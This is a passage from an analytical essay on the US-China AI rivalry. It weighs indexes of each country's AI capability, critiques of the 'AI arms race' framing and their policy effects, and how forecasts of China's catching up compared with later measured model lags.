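In the commercial driver, the error probably runs the other way. China's 48 percent of startup funding in 2017 had been 11.3 percent the year before. According to MIT Technology Review, the total for 2017 was $15.2 billion, and American startups made half of all the deals. China made only 9 percent of them, the Machine Learning Times reported, so the average Chinese deal was about seven times as large as the average American one. A few very large investments had put China in first place, and it did not stay there. ABI Research's *China’s AI Ambition Gets A Reality Check* (2019), from a market-research firm, put the United States back in front in 2018 with 52.3 percent. (The shares that Graham Allison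 gave for 2018, with China ahead, are close to these figures for 2017, so he may have had the wrong year.)

Estimates of earlier investment also differed. Ding used one that put investment in Chinese AI firms at $2.6 billion. Another, partly from Tencent's research institute, put it at $9.6 billion, a third of the world total, over an unspecified period. The table shows how Ding's index changes when only one part of it changes.

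| Version of the index | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 17 | 33 |
| Hardware counts double | 15 | 35 |
| No startup funding for 2017 | 14 | 33 |
| The higher estimate of Chinese investment | 19 | 33 |
| Supercomputers added to hardware (June 2017) | 19 | 31 |
| Tenfold Chinese advantage in data | 26 | 33 |
| Data counts 5.2 times as much as each other driver | 19 | 19 |

Any single reasonable correction to the index would still leave China well behind, although it would change the exact ratio of one half. Ding was similarly cautious. He called the index a "first-cut estimate", told readers to look at relative sizes rather than specific numbers, and noted that the index could not capture data quality or the contribution of exceptional researchers. He also warned that the conference figures stopped in 2015, in a field that was changing quickly.

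A bigger limitation is that the index describes a single moment, while Eric Schmidt, Lee and Allison were making claims about the future. Ding suggested calculating scores for past years to show a trend but did not do so. There is some sign of a trend in his conference data. Between 2010 and 2015, China's share of AAAI presentations rose from 12.1 to 20.5 percent, while the American share fell from 55.2 to 48.4 percent. To go from half of America's level in 2018 to parity in 2025, China would have had to gain on the United States by about 10 percent a year. That is fast but not absurd, so a reader could accept both Ding's index and Schmidt's worry.

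### Ding's testimony and his translations

In June 2019 Ding testified before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. He described the testimony two months later on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019). By then he had become frustrated with the question of who was "ahead in AI", because it lumps together things a country can be good or bad at separately. He cited an article's claim that China led the world in one kind of neural network, which left unclear whether China led in publishing papers about it, training experts in it or using it.

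He compared national capability in three ways for the commission: by scientific inputs and outputs, such as research spending and publications; by layer of the industry, from basic software and chips to finished applications; and by subfield. China had real strengths in some subfields. It published about 900 patents on face recognition in 2017, while applicants in the United States filed fewer than 150. He also saw a possible Chinese advantage in processing the Chinese language. But he thought Google's Waymo and General Motors' Cruise were "lapping the field" in self-driving cars, and by one count the United States had filed more than seven times as many military patents mentioning autonomous or unmanned systems as China.

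Ding concluded that China was not poised to overtake the United States in AI technology, because the United States had structural advantages in research quality, the basic layers of the industry and key subfields. The index cannot support a conclusion this strong about the future. The conclusion depends on those advantages eroding slowly, which is more plausible for chip design than for conference papers. Imbrie, Kania and Laskai, writing for CSET, also saw American advantages as durable. They thought that American strengths in hardware, talent and basic research could take decades to build, although they credited China with excelling in commercial applications.

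The commission's annual report that November, as summarized by TechNode (2019), found China's chip industry largely inferior and its talent scarcer than America's. It still warned that Chinese uses of AI could undermine American economic leadership and give China an advantage in war.

Ding thought that many Western readers overrated China because they did not know what Chinese companies were doing. He published *ChinAI*, a weekly newsletter of translated Chinese writing on AI. In April 2019, after a year of this work, he wrote that Chinese outlets translated and analyzed important Western reports, research results and even opinion articles within a day or two, but that very little Chinese writing was translated for Western readers. Chinese researchers could therefore follow the American debate almost as it happened, while most American analysts of China depended on whatever someone had chosen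 to translate.

One of his examples bears on the argument from data. Li Guofei, who was well known among Chinese investors, interviewed people inside Tencent, the owner of the messaging service WeChat, and reported that customer data was scattered among departments that treated it as private property. The team that ran WeChat's advertising algorithms belonged to another department and could not use the WeChat team's data. Li also found that "pitifully few" engineers worked only on improving algorithms. A second Chinese article argued that among the country's four technology giants only Baidu and Huawei were "really doing AI", since few Chinese companies made the chips and basic software that applications run on.

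These examples support Ding's view that outsiders exaggerated what Chinese companies could do, but two articles are a small sample, and journalists everywhere like to report that famous companies are disorganized inside. The language gap also complicates his argument, because readers who cannot follow Chinese sources may miss strengths as easily as weaknesses. If Chinese engineers were reading American research within days, Lee was right that an American lead in publishing ideas would not hold China back for long.

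### Papers and researchers

The Allen Institute's projection of highly cited papers, which Allison used, was the measurement most favorable to China in 2019. In *China May Overtake US in AI Research*, Cady and Etzioni analyzed more than two million AI papers. They ranked each year's papers by citations and counted how many of the most-cited came from each country. China had passed the United States in total papers in 2006, long before the State Council's plan. Among the most-cited tenth of papers, the American share fell from 47 percent in 1982 to 29 percent in 2018, while China's rose to 26.5 percent.

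The dates Allison quoted came from straight lines that Cady and Etzioni fitted to the last five years of data. Their forecast for the top tenth of papers is modest, because it requires a gap of only 2.5 percentage points to close in a little over a year. The forecast for the top hundredth extends a five-year trend seven years into the future. According to TechNode's *China may overtake the US with the best AI research* (2019), even Lee thought that "the time horizon is farther out".

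The method was rough in places. The institute treated organizations with web addresses ending in .com or .edu as American, and identified Chinese ones by .cn, .hk or words in their names. A paper counted as Chinese if any of its authors worked at a Chinese institution, and about 5.5 percent of American papers also counted as Chinese. Microsoft's large Beijing laboratory was missing from the list of top Chinese institutions, perhaps because of a fault in the data. Cady and Etzioni had not yet checked whether authors tend to cite their compatriots, which would raise the citation counts of a country that publishes many papers. They noted that citations take time to build up, so the counts might understate the quality of recent Chinese work. They also reported that the United States was "firmly ahead" in best-paper awards.

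*Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019), by the Chicago think tank MacroPolo, covers the authors at the 2018 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of the 113 authors with papers chosen for talks, ten were born in China, and all ten were working at American institutions or about to join one. About a quarter of the other 3,824 authors were born in China. Of that quarter, 59 percent worked for American institutions and 33 percent for Chinese ones.

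The second pair of percentages comes from a random sample of 69 authors with Chinese surnames. The margin of error on the 59 percent is therefore about 12 points either way, which is wide but still supports the finding that more of them worked for American institutions than for Chinese ones. MacroPolo assigned each employer to the country of its headquarters, so a Chinese researcher at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing counted as working for an American institution. That rule is better for measuring who owns the research than for measuring where the skills are, since, as Ding noted, more than 500 of that laboratory's former interns were working for large Chinese technology companies.

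Two months later MacroPolo's *China's AI Talent Base Is Growing, and then Leaving* (2019) extended the count over a decade. This time "Chinese" meant people with a first degree from China. About 100 of them had papers at NeurIPS in 2009 and nearly 1,000 a decade later, when they made up roughly a quarter of all authors. Around three-quarters of those who had published there during the decade were working outside China, and 85 percent of those had gone to the United States.

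China was thus training a rapidly growing number of top researchers, and most of them worked in America. This supports Ding's view of where capability lay in 2019. It also means that part of the American lead depended on Chinese graduates still wanting to come and the US government still letting them in. MacroPolo warned that visa restrictions and talk of Chinese students as spies were just starting to affect the flow of graduates, and that figures on where people had already gone might be slow to show it.

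### Data and a second index

MacroPolo's *Much Ado About Data* (2019), by Matt Sheehan, also challenged the claim that China simply had more data. It compared China and the United States on five dimensions of data. According to the South China Morning Post's *Think China's data is an unbeatable AI advantage?*, Sheehan judged the two countries tied on quantity, with China ahead on depth and access and the United States ahead on quality and diversity.

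Sheehan explained the surprising tie on quantity by pointing to users abroad. WeChat had 1.1 billion users, nearly all of them Chinese, while Facebook had 2.3 billion around the world. He defined depth as how many aspects of a person's life a company can see, and he agreed with Lee that Chinese phones recorded far more of what people did offline. China had an advantage in access because city governments shared the output of surveillance and traffic cameras with companies, though many of the cameras had no AI attached. American hospitals, companies and government offices had kept better digital records for longer. American companies' global services also let them train their systems on a wider range of faces, accents and languages.

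Sheehan called his assessment "relatively subjective", and it contains no scores to add up. It is useful because it shows that the better source of data depends on the product. A company building a shopping app would prefer China's data, and one building a diagnostic tool might well prefer America's. He also thought that methods such as reinforcement learning, in which a system generates its own training data by simulation, could make user data less important and chips and research talent more important. Samm Sacks of New America told the newspaper that the "myth" of a Chinese data advantage was helping people in the United States argue against privacy regulation.

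Castro, McLaughlin and Chivot (2019) combined more of these measurements than anyone else. *Who Is Winning the AI Race*, their report for the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, compared China, the United States and the European Union on about 30 indicators in six categories. They allotted 100 points across the indicators and divided each indicator's points among the three in proportion to their results, or by rank where good numbers were lacking.

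| Category (points available) | China | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talent (15) | 2.1 | 6.7 | 6.2 |
| Research (15) | 3.6 | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| Development, mainly companies, funding and patents (25) | 4.8 | 14.9 | 5.3 |
| Adoption (10) | 7.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Data (25) | 11.6 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| Hardware (10) | 2.5 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| Total | 32.3 | 44.2 | 23.5 |

China did best in adoption and data, and came third, behind Europe, in talent, research and development. Its enormous lead in adoption partly reflects its size, because the indicators count workers in firms that use or are testing AI. China led by only 32 percent to 22 in the share of firms that had adopted AI. When Castro and colleagues adjusted every category for the size of the workforce, the United States rose to 58.2 points and China fell to 17.5, behind Europe's 24.3. The adjusted scores are useful for judging how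 advanced an economy is, but the unadjusted totals are more relevant to national power, which was what worried most people in Washington.

China had 73 percent of America's score in this comparison and only about half in Ding's. Castro and colleagues also judged that China was improving faster than either of its rivals, so they were less dismissive of the Chinese challenge than Ding was. But they gave data 25 points and hardware 10. If those two weights were swapped, China would score about 29 and the United States about 48. Without data and adoption, China has 37 percent of the American score, compared with 39 percent in Ding's index without data. China's position in chips, research and companies is closely similar in the two indexes, which differ mainly in how much its data and users add to its score.

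## The "AI arms race" description and its critics

Eric Schmidt rejected the phrase "arms race" when a State Department official raised it with him in November 2017, and Kai-Fu Lee wanted to avoid all Cold War metaphors. Headline writers and politicians used the phrase anyway. People had been using it for several years before China's plan, and for most of that time it had little to do with China.

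### Before China's plan

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) used the phrase "AI arms race" for a mathematical model in which teams of developers are tempted to skimp on safety in order to finish first. An essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, came closer to the phrase's later meaning. Brian Tomasik, who wrote and revised the essay between 2013 and early 2016, called building AI "the ultimate arms race" and named the United States and China as possible racers. He worried that publicity would speed up such a race.

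Most people who came across the phrase in those years did so in discussions of killer robots. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which more than 34,000 people have now signed, asked whether humanity should start "a global AI arms race" or prevent one. The signatories meant a race to build weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention. They wanted a ban on these weapons, which they expected to become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" because they need no rare or costly materials. Geist (2016), in *It's already too late to stop the AI arms race*, answered that researchers should help to manage the race instead, partly because some of the riskiest military uses of AI do not involve choosing targets. When the Future of Life Institute (2017) asked AI researchers about an arms race in March 2017, they still talked about treaties on autonomous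 weapons.

These writers all used the phrase as a warning. After the summer of 2017, it increasingly meant a contest between two countries in commerce and research as well as weapons, and many of the people who used it wanted their side to win.

### Putin's remark

On 1 September 2017, Russian President Vladimir Putin told students in Yaroslavl that the leader in AI would "become the ruler of the world". *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (Meyer, 2017) took the quotation from RT, a state-funded Russian outlet. The quotation does not appear in the Kremlin's transcript of Putin's opening remarks, *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), so the wording comes from press reports, which agree closely.

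Putin added that a monopoly would be "strongly undesirable" and promised that Russia would share its knowledge of AI with other nations, according to AAP's wire story *Putin* (2017). Gant News also reported his objection to a monopoly. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) quoted Putin's famous sentence in its opening lines but left out both the objection and the promise.

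Putin did have war in mind, predicting that drones would fight future wars and that a side whose drones had lost would have to surrender. But he was not talking about China or the United States, and as president of a country well behind both in AI, he had an obvious reason to dislike an AI monopoly. The remark shows that one head of state, speaking to schoolchildren, described the stakes as very high, but it is not evidence of what Beijing intended.

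### Counting the phrase

In November 2018 Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding reviewed Lee's *AI Superpowers* for *Foreign Affairs*. Their review, *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, reported that Google had fewer than 300 results for "AI arms race" from before 2016 and more than 50,000 by the time they wrote, and that the news database LexisNexis was adding an article on the subject almost every week.

Those two figures are not directly comparable. The second apparently covers everything online by late 2018, including pages that attack the phrase, and Google's totals are rough estimates. People were also writing far more about AI in general. The rise of more than 160-fold shows that a rare expression had become familiar, but it does not measure how many people believed it or whether it made up a growing share of what people read about AI.

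In *Mainframes* (2020), CSET researchers searched more than 4,000 articles from Reuters, Defense One and *Foreign Affairs* for descriptions of AI as a race or contest. The number of such articles grew between 2012 and 2019, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015, two years before China's AI plan. *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021) compared the description of AI as a competition with three others in 125,567 articles on AI from US news sources.

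| Description of AI | Uses, 2012–2020 | Uses in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 | Year of peak share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% | 2015 |
| Economic gold rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% | 2018 |
| World without work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% | 2015 |
| Killer robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% | 2015 |

Competition was the most common of the four, but more than 95 percent of the articles used none of them. The share that used any again peaked in 2015, perhaps partly because of the autonomous-weapons letter of that July, then fell and leveled out, so by this measure China's plan had no visible effect on American press coverage.

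The category is much wider than an arms race, though. The search counted uses of AI within 20 characters of words such as "battle", "competition" and "rivalry", whether the rivals were countries or companies. Google was the organization mentioned most often. Three press-release services (PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire) supplied 509 of the 1,702 uses, or about 30 percent, and most of those presumably came from companies advertising themselves. Talk of a contest between the United States and China could therefore have grown a great deal while the category's share stayed flat.

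CSET's *Mainframes* sorts uses of competitive language by whether they were meant to explain the world, criticize the competitive description or motivate a change, and finds that most were explanations. Among Americans, articles most often linked the motivating use to people from technology companies, the Senate and the Defense Department.

### The case for the description

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist then at the University of Pennsylvania, set out the military stakes more carefully than most people who used the phrase "AI arms race", although he also wrote one of the main criticisms of it. AI could steer vehicles without even a remote human operator, interpret information, and help plan and direct battles. The Pentagon's Project Maven, for example, was teaching algorithms to analyze drone video. Horowitz warned that a leading military could invent something and lose out to whoever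 used it better, as the Royal Navy had with the aircraft carrier. It invented the carrier in 1918 and imagined it as a source of spotter planes for battleships, but the Japanese and American navies turned it into a moving airfield and changed naval warfare.

Horowitz argued that the advantage of being first depends on where the technology comes from. If armies adapt commercial algorithms, rivals can do the same and leads will be short. Leads will last longer if the important systems come out of closed military research, or if they need so much computing power that only the richest countries and companies can build them. He left the question open in 2018. The cost of training the most capable models has since made the computing-power scenario much more plausible.

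Later writers applied the first-mover argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. According to an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, the advantage of building AGI first is so large that each side has an incentive to launch an unsafe system before its rival does. If that is right, "race" accurately describes a dangerous competition.

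Others valued the phrase for its effect on Washington. Graham Allison wrote in The National Interest that his purpose was "to sound an alarm", and in the same paragraph he listed the dangers of an unconstrained arms race among the questions still to answer. Years later, Samm Sacks of New America told Transformer, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." She meant this as a criticism, but it gives some support to Allison's tactics, though not to the accuracy of the description.

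### A technology with many uses

Horowitz's main objection was that AI is not a weapon. He compared it to electricity or the internal combustion engine, which went into thousands of products, some of them military. In Foreign Policy's *The Algorithms of August* (2018), he noted that private investors in North America had put $15 billion to $23 billion into AI in 2016, more than ten times the US government's unclassified spending on it. Heather Roff made the same objection in the title of a 2019 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which says that the AI "arms race" isn't one. In *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, Pascal and Hwang (2019) questioned what the goal of such a race would be. Machine learning is a set of statistical tools for tasks from recognizing objects to composing music, and they could not see what it would mean for a country to be "better" at all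 of them.

The reply is that a technology with many uses can still lead to arms races over some of them. The combustion engine is not a weapon, but governments raced to build tanks and bombers that ran on it. Horowitz accepted this. His *Foreign Policy* article opens by predicting an AI arms race, then says there will be many, among many countries. He disagreed with the headlines about how many races there were and who was in them.

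He also limited his argument to narrow AI, systems built for one task, because experts disagreed about whether anything more general was decades or centuries away. The 2018 objection therefore does not cover AGI, which would be something to reach first because a single system would do the work of all the separate tools.

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that even the race to build very powerful AI has no finish line, because knowledge about how to build it leaks. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, and kept its methods quiet. But competitors now knew that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had a similar ability. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads have lasted for decades in stealth aircraft and in the most advanced machines for printing chips, where success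 depends on factories, capital and skills that nobody has written down. They are probably right that a lead in AI won't last if algorithms are the scarce ingredient, but if chips are, AI looks more like these exceptions.

### Two entangled industries

In 2018 the American and Chinese AI industries were hard to separate, so it was inaccurate to describe them as separate competitors in a race. American progress depended partly on Chinese researchers, while China's depended partly on American chips and published American research.

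Zwetsloot and colleagues thought that exaggerating China's strengths encouraged people to treat every gain for one country as a loss for the other, and that Lee had done this despite his own warnings. They disputed his idea that AI's recent progress came from a single breakthrough, since researchers had improved deep learning through many small and medium-sized innovations and were still doing so. They also doubted that China's advantages in consumer data would add much to its military power.

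The entanglement objection described 2018 well but was a poor guide to what the two governments would do next. Entanglement offers less protection against an arms race than it seems to. Britain and Germany were important trading partners while they built battleships against each other before 1914. Governments can also cut ties, and Washington has cut many. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China in 2025, mention that the US Commerce Department had put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of China's main research institutes, on its export blacklist, which made joint work on AI governance harder.

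### Haste and safety

In a 2018 conference paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge distinguished the dangers of talking about a race from those of an actual race. They argued that the talk alone could do harm if it led people to cut corners on safety or see each other as enemies. Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, agreed in *Foreign Affairs* (2019) that the perception of a race could push countries into deploying unsafe systems. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma*, Meserole (2018) applied the idea from international relations that one state's defensive preparations look like a threat to another, which responds in kind, leaving both less secure.

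The 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues shows how hostility alone could make AI more dangerous. Suppose one team is ahead of its rival in capability by an amount Δ, and both teams know it. Each chooses a level of precaution *s* between 0 and 1, which slows it down by *s* and is also its chance of avoiding a disaster if it wins. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and its rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity.

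If the leader takes precautions *s*, the rival can expect (1 − *e*)*s* from letting it win. To overtake, the rival must cut its own precautions below *s* − Δ, so it can expect no more than that from winning. The leader is secure as long as

*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ / *e*.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the leader can take precautions of 0.5. If enmity doubles to 0.8, it can take precautions of only 0.25, and the chance of disaster rises from one half to three quarters. This happens because the teams mind losing more, although neither has become more capable. Critics feared that talk of an arms race would have this effect.

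The best reply to the critics of racing is that a bigger lead also allows more precautions. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race to build a lead, part of which it could later use for safety. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, answer that he assumes China would not attack first and Washington would want to use its lead that way. Sarah Kreps made a different case for speed in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), arguing that faster AGI development could make relations between the powers more stable.

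Another, more ordinary reply is that AI companies would hurry anyway because they compete for customers and investment. That limits how much a change of vocabulary could improve safety. But some of the predicted effect has appeared in official language. Arbel and Tokson quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who cited the race as his reason for an instruction to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between an AI system's behavior and human intentions.

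### What cooperation might have offered

Pascal and Hwang still thought the United States should stay ahead in military AI and be realistic about Chinese surveillance, but they distinguished leading from winning. A leader, in their view, also shapes the rules and keeps the competition from turning into a war. They wanted official talks with China and Russia about AI safety and the use of AI in nuclear command, joint work by researchers and companies, and shared projects on problems such as pandemics and disaster response. An arms race would make all of this harder, because countries don't share data and software with an enemy.

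The obvious difficulty is checking that the other side keeps its word. Rendall and colleagues, who favor cooperation, admit that AI is harder to count than planes and missiles. Algorithms are also harder to inspect than missile silos because a country can copy or hide them. This is a serious problem for limits on what each side may build, but a smaller one for talks, shared standards and statements of principle.

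Something close to Pascal and Hwang's first proposal happened in November 2024, when President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. By then, the United States had been restricting chip sales to China for two years, and talk of a race was widespread. The agreement had no means of verification and required neither side to give up anything it was known to want. Still, it counts against the claim that countries can't reach agreements until they stop racing.

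### Into American policy

The first official American response was mild. In February 2019, President Trump signed an executive order, the American AI Initiative, directing federal agencies to prioritize AI research, open up government data and computing power, and train workers. The order referred to "strategic competitors" without naming China and provided no new money.

The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up and Schmidt chaired, was more direct, writing in its interim report that November that developments in AI "cannot be separated from the emerging strategic competition with China", as quoted by Pascal and Hwang. The commission also recommended talks with China and Russia in that report, a recommendation that Pascal and Hwang thought had received too little attention. In its final report in 2021, according to Transformer, the commission asked for five times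 as much Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.

Companies had earlier used the arms race story to seek government money and argue against regulation. In 2017, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restrictions on facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead of American ones.

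The largest step came in October 2022, when the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines for making them. The official reasons were China's military and its surveillance of its own people. But a month earlier Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had made an argument that follows the logic of a race. He said that the United States had once aimed to stay only a couple of generations ahead in technologies such as advanced chips, but must now keep as large a lead as possible.

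It is less clear that the phrase "AI arms race" caused the chip controls. Transformer, drawing on a report in *Wired*, traces much of the work on the controls to a few officials with ties to CSET. CSET researchers had written in *Mainframes* that the arms-race narrative "obscures more than it reveals", but someone who rejects the phrase can still support controls to keep the best chips from China's armed forces. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) identifies an earlier cause, the habit among officials and commentators of treating AI as a matter of national security.

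The language grew stronger despite the criticism. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, where Ding had testified five years earlier, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a House Republican who told a hearing that "we are in an arms race with China", and a Democratic and a Republican senator who both spoke of beating China. The Trump administration titled its AI Action Plan of July 2025 "Winning the Race". The plan's first sentence describes the United States as being in a race for "global dominance", and the plan compares this with the space race.

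The Biden and Trump administrations meant different things by winning the race. Senior Biden officials wanted to reach AGI before China did, so they tried to keep chips away from Chinese laboratories. Trump's Action Plan defines winning as having the largest AI "ecosystem", and David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said winning meant a world running on American technology. By that definition, selling chips to China can count as winning, and the administration has since allowed Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to ship its H200 there under certain conditions. Describing AI as an arms race made it a priority for both presidents but gave them almost no guidance on the most important decision, whether to sell chips to China.

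By the autumn of 2026, Trump was declaring that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall et al.). Putin had told students in Yaroslavl much the same thing in 2017.

### Whether the description came true

Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. In a passage that appears in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he argues that the story of a US–China race for global dominance began as a fiction and in significant respects still is one. A race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and he finds the stronger versions of the story almost exclusively in the West. He thinks the real race to AGI is between mostly American companies.

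Chinese policy gives him considerable support. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive recent AI plan, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer, and deals with spreading AI through ordinary industries. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, as a crash program would probably require. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke report that most of China's influential policy advisers do not think AGI is close.

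These sources amount to roughly one view published in several outlets. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote both the 2018 paper on race rhetoric and the article in The Wire China, and the history in Transformer draws on research he did with its author. Public documents are also imperfect evidence of what a secretive government is doing. "Fiction" is too strong a word for the rivalry as a whole, because the language of the 2017 plan was openly competitive. Western writers added the idea that the competition had a single prize, that the prize was military or total, and that China was already pursuing it.

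Recent writers still disagree about whether there is an AI race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), deny that a race to AGI is under way, and in October 2026 they and Rendall still thought it far from clear that there was one. They see nothing like the secrecy and controls of the nuclear arms race, and take the loosening of American chip controls as a sign that even Washington is not racing consistently. Niall Ferguson, in a June 2026 paper for the Hoover Institution, counts two "barely controlled" races, one among a few companies and one between the superpowers. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under Biden, argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that the competition is splitting across many domains and that the two countries are on different paths.

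Part of the disagreement is over what "arms race" means. If it means two armed forces spending heavily to outdo each other in AI, there is little evidence of one. Scharre told Rodriguez, an interviewer, that AI takes up about 1 percent of the US defense budget, and he prefers to speak of a competition in adoption. If it means two governments sprinting to AGI, one government has at times talked and acted that way, and the other has not done so publicly. If it means a broad technological rivalry, in which each government treats the other's progress as a threat and acts on it, the term was an exaggeration in 2017, when Li Meng was inviting Google and Amazon to open laboratories in China, but it is a fair description now.

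The talk of a race probably helped bring this about, but it is impossible to say how much, since the two countries were also falling out over trade, Taiwan and much else. Paul Triolo, one of DigiChina's translators in 2017, complained in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that zero-sum thinking about AI had "seized Washington", including most of its think tanks. The talk has also had some effect in China. Samm Sacks was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. At one meeting there, a Chinese participant pointed to the plan's first line and said it made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

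## How the forecasts of China's AI capability turned out

No Chinese company has built the world's most capable AI model. Eric Schmidt had thought China would "possibly" be level with the United States around 2022. Graham Allison expected China to catch up around 2025 and then quickly pull ahead, and in 2018 Kai-Fu Lee expected it to have a slight lead within about five years. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

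The seven-month lag also counts against the skeptics. Jeffrey Ding's index put China's AI capability at half of America's in 2018, but that did not mean Chinese products were half as good or many years behind.

### The most capable models

In 2017 most forecasters were thinking of systems built for one task, such as recognizing faces or predicting who would repay a loan. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people came to judge a country's AI mainly by its large language models, general-purpose systems that learn from text and can write, program and reason. China started badly with these models, but the German broadcaster DW describes it as having gone from up to five years behind to just a few months behind.

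Most people outside the field noticed the change in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. The hedge-fund manager Liang Wenfeng had founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou less than two years earlier. R1 is a reasoning model like OpenAI's o1, and anyone can download it. DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on, cost about $5.6 million in rented computing time, excluding earlier research and failed experiments. Investors feared that good models might need few chips, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day.

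Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimates that R1 trailed the American frontier by 130 days. He takes a model's score on the day its developer makes it available for download, then finds the first public proprietary model that scored as high. By another measure, R1 briefly matched the best American system in February 2025, according to Business Today's (2026) report on Stanford's annual AI Index. That is almost exactly when Allison expected China to catch up, but China did not then quickly overtake the United States, as he had also expected.

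R1 is compatible with Ding's index, because the index averaged inputs such as chips, researchers and companies. A country with half of another's inputs can still copy the other's best product in four months, and Ding had written that Chinese researchers could do the same with new algorithms. By number of notable models, the two countries are still about as far apart as he thought. Caixin Global (2026), summarizing the latest AI Index, reports 50 American models and 30 Chinese ones.

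There is also some doubt about how much R1 could do. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that nobody used it for economically valuable work, whereas two Chinese models of summer 2026, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, can do many of the programming tasks that American companies charge for. On Interconnects, Nathan Lambert, an American developer of open models, attributed R1 to one laboratory's speed in adopting a new method, and Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, to scaling up data, algorithms and everything else already known to work. That makes K3 better evidence than R1 of a lasting ability.

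### How many months

The most careful tests come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing center. It treats models as students and test questions as exam questions of varying difficulty. If a model has capability θ and a question has difficulty δ, the chance of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI finds the θ and δ that best fit all the results, then converts θ to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. When CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, the model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving a given task.

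The gap between GPT-5.5 and V4 varied widely by task. The two models scored within about three percentage points of each other on three sets of contest mathematics. GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent and V4 44 percent on translating software between programming languages, and 79 and 46 percent on abstract puzzles. Overall, V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

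The results that DeepSeek published for V4 suggest a lag of only two months, by CAISI's reading. DeepSeek's own technical paper puts the lag at three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The choice of tests seems to explain much of the difference. Developers can train toward public tests, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the answer, but it committed to its tests before seeing the results, which makes cherry-picking less likely.

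Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) estimated a shorter lag. It found that a Chinese model released in June performed about as well as an American model released the previous December. The table compares the estimates.

| Source | What it compares with the US frontier | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| Raschka | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 130 days |
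| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek | The same model | 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 95 days |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 64 days at release, 93 by 3 December |

Raschka's figures for release days show the lag at its lowest, because it grows by a day every day until the next Chinese release. He also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

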